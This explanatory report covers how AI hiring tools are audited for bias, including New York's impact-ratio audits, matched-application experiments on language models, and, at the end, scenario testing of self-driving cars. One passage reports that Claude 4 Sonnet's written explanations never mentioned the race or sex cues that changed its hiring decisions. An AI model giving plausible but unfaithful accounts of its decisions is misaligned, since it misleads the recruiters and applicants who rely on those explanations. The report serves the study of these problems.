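The tool passes. Now suppose the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants. The cutoff is about 1.55 standard deviations above the average of the higher-scoring group and 1.75 above that of the other:

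ratio in the top 5% = [1 − Φ(1.75)] ÷ [1 − Φ(1.55)] = 0.040 ÷ 0.060 ≈ 0.66

In this example, the same scores fail, with a ratio below 0.8, once the employer advances fewer than about a third of applicants, because a small shift in a bell curve changes the tail proportionally more than the middle. The ratio is 0.76 for the top 20% and 0.70 for the top 10%. A gap between averages of about 0.28 standard deviations, the largest that passes when the cutoff is the median, gives a ratio of 0.56 for the top 5%.

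Groups can also have the same average but different spreads. If one group's standard deviation is 10% smaller, the ratio is 1 at the median but about 0.70 in the top 5%. The median also works badly for coarse grades. If more than half of applicants get the top grade, nobody scores above the median and every scoring rate is zero.

An auditor who knows the employer's cutoff can also calculate the impact ratio at that cutoff, since DCWP describes its calculations as a minimum. Gerchick and colleagues found some reports that gave results for several cutoffs. But the audit law does not require an employer to act on any result. In DCWP's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking the audit law, although it could still face a claim under discrimination law.

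### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Some applicants decline to give their race or sex, and some employers never ask. The auditor leaves these people out of the ratios but must report how many there are. DCWP forbids auditors to infer the missing information, for instance by guessing race from a name. This keeps wrong guesses out of the figures but leaves large gaps. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex for some applicants, and in several audits the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

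They also worked out how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of another x applicants is unknown. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between:

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

DCWP's résumé example has 250 such applicants. For Black applicants, s is 170 and n is 390, so the selection rate could be anywhere from 26.6% to 65.6%. Dividing by the white rate of 51.7% gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, compared with 0.84 in the audit. The 250 are very unlikely to all be Black. If Black applicants make up the same share of the unknown group as of the known one, they account for about 38 of the 250, and the range narrows to between 0.77 and 0.94, which still includes failing ratios.

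Among the published audits that gave the number of people whose group was unknown, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 on the extreme assumption and 28% on the milder one. Both figures are worst cases that assume the tool rejected every unknown member of the group while the other groups' rates stayed the same. They measure the uncertainty in the audits and don't estimate how many tools are unfair.

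Even the milder assumption may be wrong. Tomar (2025) points out in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that in some settings certain groups are more likely than others to have missing records. Tomar's experiment with US census data looks more reassuring. Hiding people's race and sex changed which method of reducing bias an audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete data and a different random seed changed it in 54%. But Tomar used the complete data to measure the gaps between groups, which an auditor in New York can't do.

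### People and decisions outside the audit

New York City limits the audit to the categories in the EEO-1, a federal form on which employers report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected nearly everyone over 50 could pass. Earlier guidance from the EEOC warned that hiring software may disadvantage people with disabilities. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes the omission of age and disability partly to industry lobbying. A ratio would be a crude test for disability because disabilities vary widely. For example, a video assessment might treat most disabled applicants fairly and still fail nearly everyone who stammers.

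The city may soon have to list the categories itself, because its law refers to those that employers are "required" to report. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the EEO-1, and in December it voted to drop the requirement, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

The audit also covers only one step in hiring. It does not apply to software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because the law protects only those who have already applied for a specific position. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that a tool's output shows who received a high ranking but not who got an offer, and that human decisions after the ranking can change the outcome significantly. Small disparities multiply from one step to the next. If a group's impact ratio is 0.90 for the tool and 0.85 for the interviews that follow, its ratio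 for the two steps together is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule even though each step passes it.

### Validity studies

An impact ratio also does not measure validity. One comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that nobody can evaluate bias without information about validity. Random error can even help a tool pass. Suppose two groups' average scores are 0.3 standard deviations apart, which gives a ratio of 0.79 at the median. If a fault then adds random error as large as the original spread of scores, the gap shrinks to 0.21 of the new, wider standard deviation. The tool is now worse at telling applicants apart, but its ratio rises to 0.84 and it passes.

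The most direct way to check validity is to record applicants' scores, hire people without looking at them, and later compare the scores with a measure of performance, such as sales or supervisors' ratings. Researchers usually report the result as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both scores and performance follow bell curves and the correlation is r, the share of people in the top half of scores who also turn out to be in the top half of performers is:

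½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With a correlation of 0.3 this comes to about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Employers usually have performance data only for people who scored well, which makes a valid tool look weaker than it is. If scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, the correlation will be about 0.33 among people hired from the top half of scores and 0.23 among those from the top tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23, an employer needs performance records for about 146 people. A company that hires 20 people a year for the role would need more than seven years, and the vendor would probably have changed the tool by then. Testing current employees is quicker, but they have already learned the job and have less reason than applicants to try hard on the test.

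Employers also have little legal reason to do such studies if their ratios look good, because they have to defend a practice as job-related only if it causes a disparity. The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC was aiming to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027.

A much easier check is whether a tool gives the same person the same score twice. In *An External Stability Audit Framework* (2022), Alene Rhea and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predicted applicants' personalities from résumés and online profiles. Crystal often gave the same résumé different personality scores when it was submitted as a PDF and as plain text. Rhea's team concluded that neither product was a valid test. In standard test theory, a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. If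 applicants' scores from two file formats have a correlation of only 0.5, the tool's correlation with job performance can't exceed about 0.71, and it may be far lower.

The products tested in 2022 may have changed since, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the underlying problem is still current. Roy and colleagues found that the order of two résumés affected a language model's choice between them. An employer can run a stability test before it buys a tool, without data on job performance or on applicants' race and sex.

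The impact ratio still has strong practical advantages. It needs no performance data, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino acknowledge, so an auditor can calculate it as soon as a tool has processed enough people. A regulator can apply the same formula to a résumé screener and a video assessment and compare the results. A very low ratio is also a good reason to look more closely, whatever its cause. But the comparison works only if auditors follow the formula, and many do not. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, which cannot happen when the auditor compares every group with the one selected at the highest rate.

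### Auditor independence and access

New York's rules bar auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But the client chooses and pays the auditor. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and a vendor can commission an audit of its own tool. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' sample stated whether each tool had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm described a tool as having failed in any respect.

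The best-known audit of this kind before the New York law took effect was *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), in which Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examined seven pymetrics models. Pymetrics funded the work, and some of its employees were co-authors. The team had access to the company's source code, which outside researchers rarely get, and concluded that pymetrics had correctly implemented its own check against the four-fifths rule. It did not test whether the game scores predicted job performance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) classes this as a "collaborative" audit, carried out by an outside team without safeguards against conflicts of interest. The finding may still be correct, but readers have to trust that the team would have published a bad result. The audit also could not guarantee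 that pymetrics' other models would pass, and Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in some pymetrics positions.

Lam and colleagues accept letting clients pay for audits, provided there are strict safeguards. They list options such as banning auditors from selling the same client other services, making auditors legally liable for false assurances, and having the government select them. Several of the team work for BABL AI, which produced 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and so have a stake in keeping paid audits respectable.

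How much an auditor can discover depends on access as well as independence. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the client tests it and the auditor checks the evidence. They prefer indirect verification for New York audits, partly because auditors may be poor judges of their own tests. But the client then controls the evidence. An auditor who receives only a spreadsheet can check the arithmetic but may not notice that rows are missing. Gerchick and colleagues report that practitioners interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) had trouble getting the data they needed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and run them together with the developers, to confirm that the data came from the system in use.

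Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least "black-box" access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the outputs without seeing the code. Such access would not reveal the developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. But it protects trade secrets, can be used before any real person has applied, and provides evidence that clearly comes from the system itself. It also lets an auditor change one detail of an application, such as the name, and see whether the score changes.

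## Experiments with matched applications

Long before AI hiring tools existed, social scientists changed the names on applications to see whether the decisions changed. They call these matched-application experiments correspondence experiments. Because the researchers decide what qualifications each applicant has, a difference in qualifications can't explain a gap between matched applications, though it can explain a low impact ratio.

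### The human baseline

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with made-up résumés, randomly giving each a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. They sent about 5,000 résumés in response to about 1,300 advertisements between July 2001 and May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Few résumés of either kind received one, so the gap was only 3.1 percentage points, according to *Audits as Evidence* (2019), which reanalysed several such experiments. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names.

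AI hiring tools are now usually compared with human results from a much larger experiment. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and tried to send four pairs of applications for each job. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers also drew each applicant's education and work history at random (*A Discrimination Report Card*, 2023), so the two applications in a pair were not identical, but these differences average out over thousands of pairs.

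Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names, a gap equal to 9% of their contact rate. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women. The gaps differed little according to which outside firm ran a company's hiring website. Kline and colleagues take this as a sign that screening software did not cause the differences between companies.

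These contact rates, roughly 23% and 25%, give an impact ratio of about 0.92, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But Kline and colleagues point out that an employer nominally violates the Civil Rights Act whenever an applicant's perceived race influences its decision, although they doubt that such statistics alone would win a lawsuit. Such a violation is unequal treatment, not adverse impact, so evidence from matched applications would still matter in law if the Office of Legal Counsel's challenge to the Uniform Guidelines succeeded.

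### Moving the test to language models

A tester can send a language model the same application twice and change only the name, because the model has no memory of earlier requests unless the software supplies one. A recruiter who received both copies would probably notice. Testing a model also avoids wasting recruiters' time.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues compared this method with impact ratios, using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate each applicant from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a success, but worse if a 4 was enough. Neither result could show whether the model was biased, because the groups might have differed in experience or skill.

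The team then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups, by changing names, titles and pronouns. Across eight models, the female versions scored moderately higher than the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored moderately higher than the White ones. Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a result of no gap could mean that the model had failed to detect the applicant's race or sex.

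### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) followed the human experiment more closely and on a similar scale. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex; only their names differed. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen. They set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which removes most of the randomness.

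In this table, a positive gap favours White or male names and a negative one favours Black or female names:

| Model | Share advanced | Race gap (points) | Only the White name advanced | Only the Black name advanced | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
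| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | no data |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
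| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the human gap. It advanced 91% of candidates, so it rejected those with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names (seven after a Bonferroni correction), and the other four showed no significant gap in either direction.

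The largest race gap, in Llama-3.1-8B, corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93, so every model would pass the four-fifths rule on race. Claude 3 Haiku would narrowly fail it on sex. It advanced only a quarter of candidates, so its gap of 5.8 points in favour of women gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79. The results for GPT-oss-120b need caution because it advanced 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the sex test. The prompt was supposedly the same, so something else in the setup may have changed.

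Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then came closer to neutral. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it included only one model from before 2024. GPT-3.5 also favoured women and minorities in the teaching applications, though that may have been a different version of the model. The experiment gives firmer evidence that later models did not reproduce the human preference for White names in this task. An employer using a model that reversed this preference would still be treating applicants differently by race.

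### Why only the disagreements count

If a model advances both candidates in a pair, or rejects both, the name made no difference to the decision. Such pairs add nothing to the gap. All the information about its direction comes from pairs in which one candidate advanced and the other did not. If the model favoured neither group, these disagreements should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. Where b is the number of pairs in which only the White name advanced, and c the number in which only the Black name did:

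χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, b is 953 and c is 443, so χ² = 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. Gemma-4-31B selected just one of the two applications in only 547 pairs, favouring the White name in 193 and the Black name in 354. That gives χ² = 160² ÷ 547, or about 47, which is very strong evidence of a small gap. The usual z-test, which ignores the pairing and compares the two selection rates, would give a z of only about 1.5, so the gap could easily be chance. That test must allow for one group happening to have stronger candidates, which can't happen when the applications in each pair are identical apart from the name. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's, a tester would need about 1,000 pairs, or roughly 2,900 unpaired candidates in each group.

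The same counts show that a model with no race gap may still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable race gap, but its decision differed between the two names in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total. GPT-3.5-turbo's decision differed in 5.8%. Some of these differences may be random, since hosted models don't always repeat an answer exactly, and Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs that would separate random differences from those caused by names. If names caused the rest, GPT-5.4-mini rejected some candidates for reasons unrelated to the work, about equally often in each group.

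### When the output is a salary

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It used 2,484 anonymous résumés, each completed in twelve versions, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert trained in fairness. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, even when told to act as the fairness-trained expert. Across models and roles, the gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or from $756 to $2,715 a year.

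These versions differed in wording as well as name. A female version might describe "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" as an "understanding" professional and people manager, while the male version might describe "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" as a "technical" professional and technical lead. The work history, education and skills were the same. The wording follows research on how people tend to describe men and women, but an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

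The team therefore ran a further test on 300 résumés, swapping the name, title and pronouns separately from the description. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of four models and two roles. A male name, title and pronouns alone raised it significantly in only four of the eight. In those four, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. In Gao and colleagues' test, it advanced women more often than men, by 1.85 points, but in the recruiter role it estimated $899 more for the male versions. When only the name, title and pronouns changed, its estimate was 0.41% lower for men, a difference small enough to be chance. For this model, differences in the descriptions therefore explain most of the apparent conflict between the studies.

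They don't explain it for DeepSeek. With that model, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the recruiter's estimate by 1.47%, while the DeepSeek version that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women by 2.12 points. The two versions may differ, but a single model can also favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked seven models, most of them now obsolete, three separate questions about the same résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they generally rated women as better qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women.

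The prompts also differed. Gao and colleagues named a company and a job, while Keita and colleagues asked for a salary without specifying a vacancy. An employer that plans to use a model to shortlist applicants and suggest salary offers needs to test each use, because a good result for one is weak evidence about the other.

The salary study gives weaker evidence about race than about sex. Keita and colleagues checked whether four models could identify the intended group. The models almost always recognised the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions, but they recognised the White versions only 8% of the time and mostly answered that they could not tell. A difference between White and Black versions may therefore reflect whether a résumé mentioned any ethnic background.

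### Instructions that stop working

Many employers would try to prevent such gaps by telling the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed account of fair hiring. In simple tests like those in earlier research, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. Gaps reached 12 points in some conditions and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

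The gaps stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase praising diversity from Meta's page, and they also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir. Those phrases therefore do not seem to explain the direction of the gaps. Small changes to the task had large effects. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tested its tool and later told it to be more selective could create a gap that was absent from the test.

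Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. None of the model's written explanations mentioned either. A recruiter who read one would see a plausible judgment about skills and experience, and would have to compare the decisions on the matched résumés to see that apparent race or sex had affected the outcome.

Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni group at a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one of similar standing, such as Georgetown. The models they tested this way favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. A university can signal more than race, so this comparison isolates the effect of race less well than changing the name does.

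Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers found the direction u in which these vectors differ, on average, between texts about Black and White people, and the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction. While the model runs, they replace each vector v with:

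v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This moves every candidate to the midpoint on race and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex. In four open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, while scores on a general knowledge test dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer that rents a model from OpenAI or Google doesn't have. The experiments left out detailed job descriptions, so even these "realistic" prompts were simpler than real ones.

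### When the cue is who wrote the résumé

The same design can test cues other than race or sex. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had several language models write their own versions of each résumé and then choose between versions. Most of the models strongly favoured their own writing over a person's, even after the researchers controlled for quality. On the paper's measure, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. Preferences between different models' writing were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own versions over those of GPT-4o and Llama, but GPT-4o did not consistently favour its own over other models'.

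Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

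An audit of impact ratios would miss this problem if every group used AI writing tools equally. If one group used them less, the audit might show a disparity but not its cause. The preference also makes a hiring tool less valid, since an applicant's choice of writing software is a poor predictor of how well they would do most jobs.

### A cheap screen before launch

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is a public test that uses matched applications and costs less than $10 per model. Its hiring section has 24 invented candidates, each in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model decides whether to advance each candidate and gives a score out of 100. The test also submits identical applications more than once to measure how much their scores vary.

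That variation can look like bias. Suppose a model's scores for one application follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two scores for the same application will differ by 1.13σ on average, but the highest and lowest of six will differ by 2.53σ. A tester who compares the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeats will therefore get a ratio of about 2.25 even if the model is unbiased. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft, where they read a ratio of 2.4 as substantial disparity. Their test now compares the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeats.

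Morla and colleagues tested four models with several styles of prompt. In most cases, the spread between groups was no wider than random variation would produce. But in 4 of the 14 hiring setups, the groups ranked in a more consistent order than chance would explain. White male names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group. In one setup, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of candidates with White male names and 65% of those with Black female names, an impact ratio of 0.77. Morla and colleagues call this a screening statistic and not a finding of adverse impact, because they used 24 invented candidates rather than a real applicant pool.

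A bad result on this test is a good reason to investigate before launch, but a good result is much weaker evidence, because a gap of 2 points, like the one among human employers, amounts to half a candidate out of 24. The test also uses its own prompts, and the experiments with company descriptions show how much a different prompt can matter. An employer could use the benchmark to rule out a poor model, then run a thousand or more pairs through its own prompt and job descriptions.

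### What matched applications leave out

A gap between matched applications shows that the cue caused the difference, for that model, prompt and set of résumés. It doesn't show why the cue had that effect. A name, for example, can suggest social class as well as race, and the applicant with the disfavoured name is disadvantaged whichever one the model responds to. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class, but when Morla and colleagues asked models what the names suggested, the answers about class closely followed those about race.

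None of these experiments tested a product that employers can buy. A vendor may remove names before passing an application to the model, score each qualification separately or combine the model's output with other data. Any of these steps could shrink or create a gap. Vendors can run matched applications through the finished product, and outside researchers could too if they had access. The method doesn't suit tools such as the games that pymetrics used, which have no name to change.

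Bias can also enter through real differences in people's histories. Suppose a tool marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and more women than men have such gaps because they were caring for children. Both versions of a matched résumé contain the same gap, so the test finds no difference, although the tool rejects more women. Gaebler and colleagues describe an extreme case, a tool that deletes names and pronouns before scoring applicants. It would pass a name test but could still disadvantage a group. When they removed these details from the teaching applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and software could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

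The effect on a real applicant pool is also unknown. A gap of 2 percentage points would mean 20 fewer interviews for every 1,000 applicants with the disfavoured names, but only if the real applicants resembled the invented ones. A small change in score matters most to people near the cutoff, and how many people are near it depends on who applies and how many the employer interviews.

Barach proposes running the comparison on the applicants themselves. The software scores each person twice, the second time with race, sex and similar details set to those of the favoured group, and the method flags anyone whose result changes. In census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked most suspicious uncovered 55% of the people harmed by those details, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership alone. Barach has not tried the method on a hiring product, and it can only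 detect the effects of details that the auditor thinks to change. Even a complete list of altered scores would not show who loses a job, because that also depends on whether recruiters follow the tool's advice.

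## Scenario tests in simulation and on test tracks

In a scenario test, engineers describe a traffic situation, choose its speeds and distances, and run it to see what the car does. Like researchers who send employers matched job applications, they create the case they want to study instead of waiting for it to occur. On the road, a car may travel thousands of miles before another vehicle cuts in dangerously close. A simulator can produce hundreds of slightly different versions of that event in an afternoon.

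### From a description to a single test

The usual scheme for describing test scenarios comes from PEGASUS, a research project funded by the German economics ministry. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) sets out its three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words that experts can discuss without mathematics, such as "a slower car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the test car".

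A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of values. For the cut-in, the gap might be from 5 to 80 metres, and the test car might be closing on the other car at up to 15 metres per second. The scenario can also record how often each value occurs in real traffic. A concrete scenario, the only kind a simulator or test track can run, picks one value from each range. For example, the test car drives at 25 metres per second (56 mph), the other car drives at 15 (34 mph), and the gap is 25 metres.

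*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) summarises the rest of the PEGASUS method. Engineers draw scenarios from recorded traffic and expert knowledge, add pass criteria, store both in a database, and then compare the test results with the safety claims they want to make. Using recorded traffic keeps the ranges realistic. For a cut-in test described below, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of driving data.

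Software can now do some of the conversion. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a formal description of a scenario, such as one car overtaking another, and produces runnable simulations within minutes. The program also checks that each run matches the description. Without this check, engineers might count a cut-in test as passed even though no car cut in.

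### Simulation, hardware and track

In a software simulation, one program moves the road users and passes their positions, or artificial sensor data, to the driving software. The driving software decides how to steer and brake, and the simulator works out where the car goes next. This takes few enough resources that developers can repeat it after every change to the code.

In a hardware test, the driving software runs on the car's own computer, sometimes with real brakes or steering attached, while a simulator supplies the traffic. Engineers can find delays that a pure simulation leaves out. If the test car is closing on a vehicle ahead at 10 metres per second, an extra delay of 0.2 seconds shortens the gap by 2 metres.

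A track test adds real tyres, sensors and weather. To avoid hurting anyone, Liu and colleagues mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over. The platforms adjusted their motion so that each test began at the intended distance and speed. Such tests take far longer to set up than a simulation, so engineers have to choose them carefully. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018) reports that PEGASUS uses simulators to run the regular scenarios continuously and test tracks for the critical ones.

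### When a crash counts as a failure

An obvious pass mark is that the car must never crash. But some cut-ins leave no room for any car to stop. If the other car holds its speed, the test car is closing on it at v, and the gap is d, the least constant braking that avoids a crash is:

braking needed = v² ÷ 2d

Liu and colleagues grade each case by this kind of calculation. They leave out trivial cases and those that need harder braking than a dry road allows (about 7.1 metres per second squared, or m/s²). The car must avoid a collision in every other case.

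UN Regulation 157 uses a human standard instead. The regulation, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record (2020), governs type approval for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways at Level 3. It includes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. The European Commission's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models separate preventable situations, in which the system is expected to avoid a crash, from unpreventable ones.

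*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes both models. In the simpler one, the driver notices a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the driver brakes, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres at full braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres.

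| Gap at the start of the cut-in | Braking needed if the car brakes at once | Risk level under Liu and colleagues' thresholds | Simpler UN driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | 1.3 m/s² | Low | Avoids the crash |
| 25 metres | 2.0 m/s² | Medium | Avoids the crash |
| 15 metres | 3.3 m/s² | Medium | Crashes |
| 8 metres | 6.3 m/s² | High | Crashes |
| 6 metres | 8.3 m/s² | Impossible | Crashes |

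With 15 metres available, a crash would not count as a failure under the UN model, but an automated system that started braking within 0.3 seconds would need only about 12.5 metres to avoid it. A pass mark based on human reactions therefore allows a system to pass even if it reacts more slowly than it could.

The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the threat, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent. Olleja's team tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a US study that filmed more than 3,000 volunteers driving. They replaced the driver's emergency braking in each record with the model's. The simpler model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three cases, while the fuzzy model generally braked much earlier than the drivers.

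The comparison somewhat overstates how well human drivers perform, because the researchers used only near-crashes, which the drivers had all avoided, and left out distracted drivers. But the models are supposed to represent an attentive driver. If the simpler model is the standard, a system could pass despite crashing where attentive people would not.

Waymo, the US driverless taxi company, built a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), which models someone who is sober and always watching the danger. Its reaction time depends on how surprising the other road user's behaviour is, so it responds sooner to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. NIEON is a harder standard to meet than the average driver, because real drivers are sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

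### Replaying fatal crashes

Engineers can also take scenarios from real fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then substituted a simulated Waymo car for one of the people involved.

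In 52 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. Many of those drivers had been speeding or had run a red light, so software would avoid many of the same crashes just by obeying the law. In another 39 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes (82%) and made four less severe. The other three were unchanged, generally because another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

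Waymo later compared its software with NIEON on a smaller set of fatal crashes, again in the responding role. NIEON prevented 62.5% of them and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. In its wider collision-avoidance programme, the company makes the same comparison on many more scenarios, taken from human crash records, its own driving and experts' knowledge of hazards.

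These results are good evidence that Waymo's software could handle the dangers that had killed people in Chandler. But Waymo ran the tests itself, on software it has since replaced. A list of crashes that human drivers caused also can't include the kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

### Making rare dangers common

Replays show whether a car can handle a danger, but not how often it would crash in ordinary traffic. Importance sampling can estimate that rate without hundreds of millions of simulated miles. Engineers make dangerous situations much more common in the test than in real life, then give each result less weight to correct for this.

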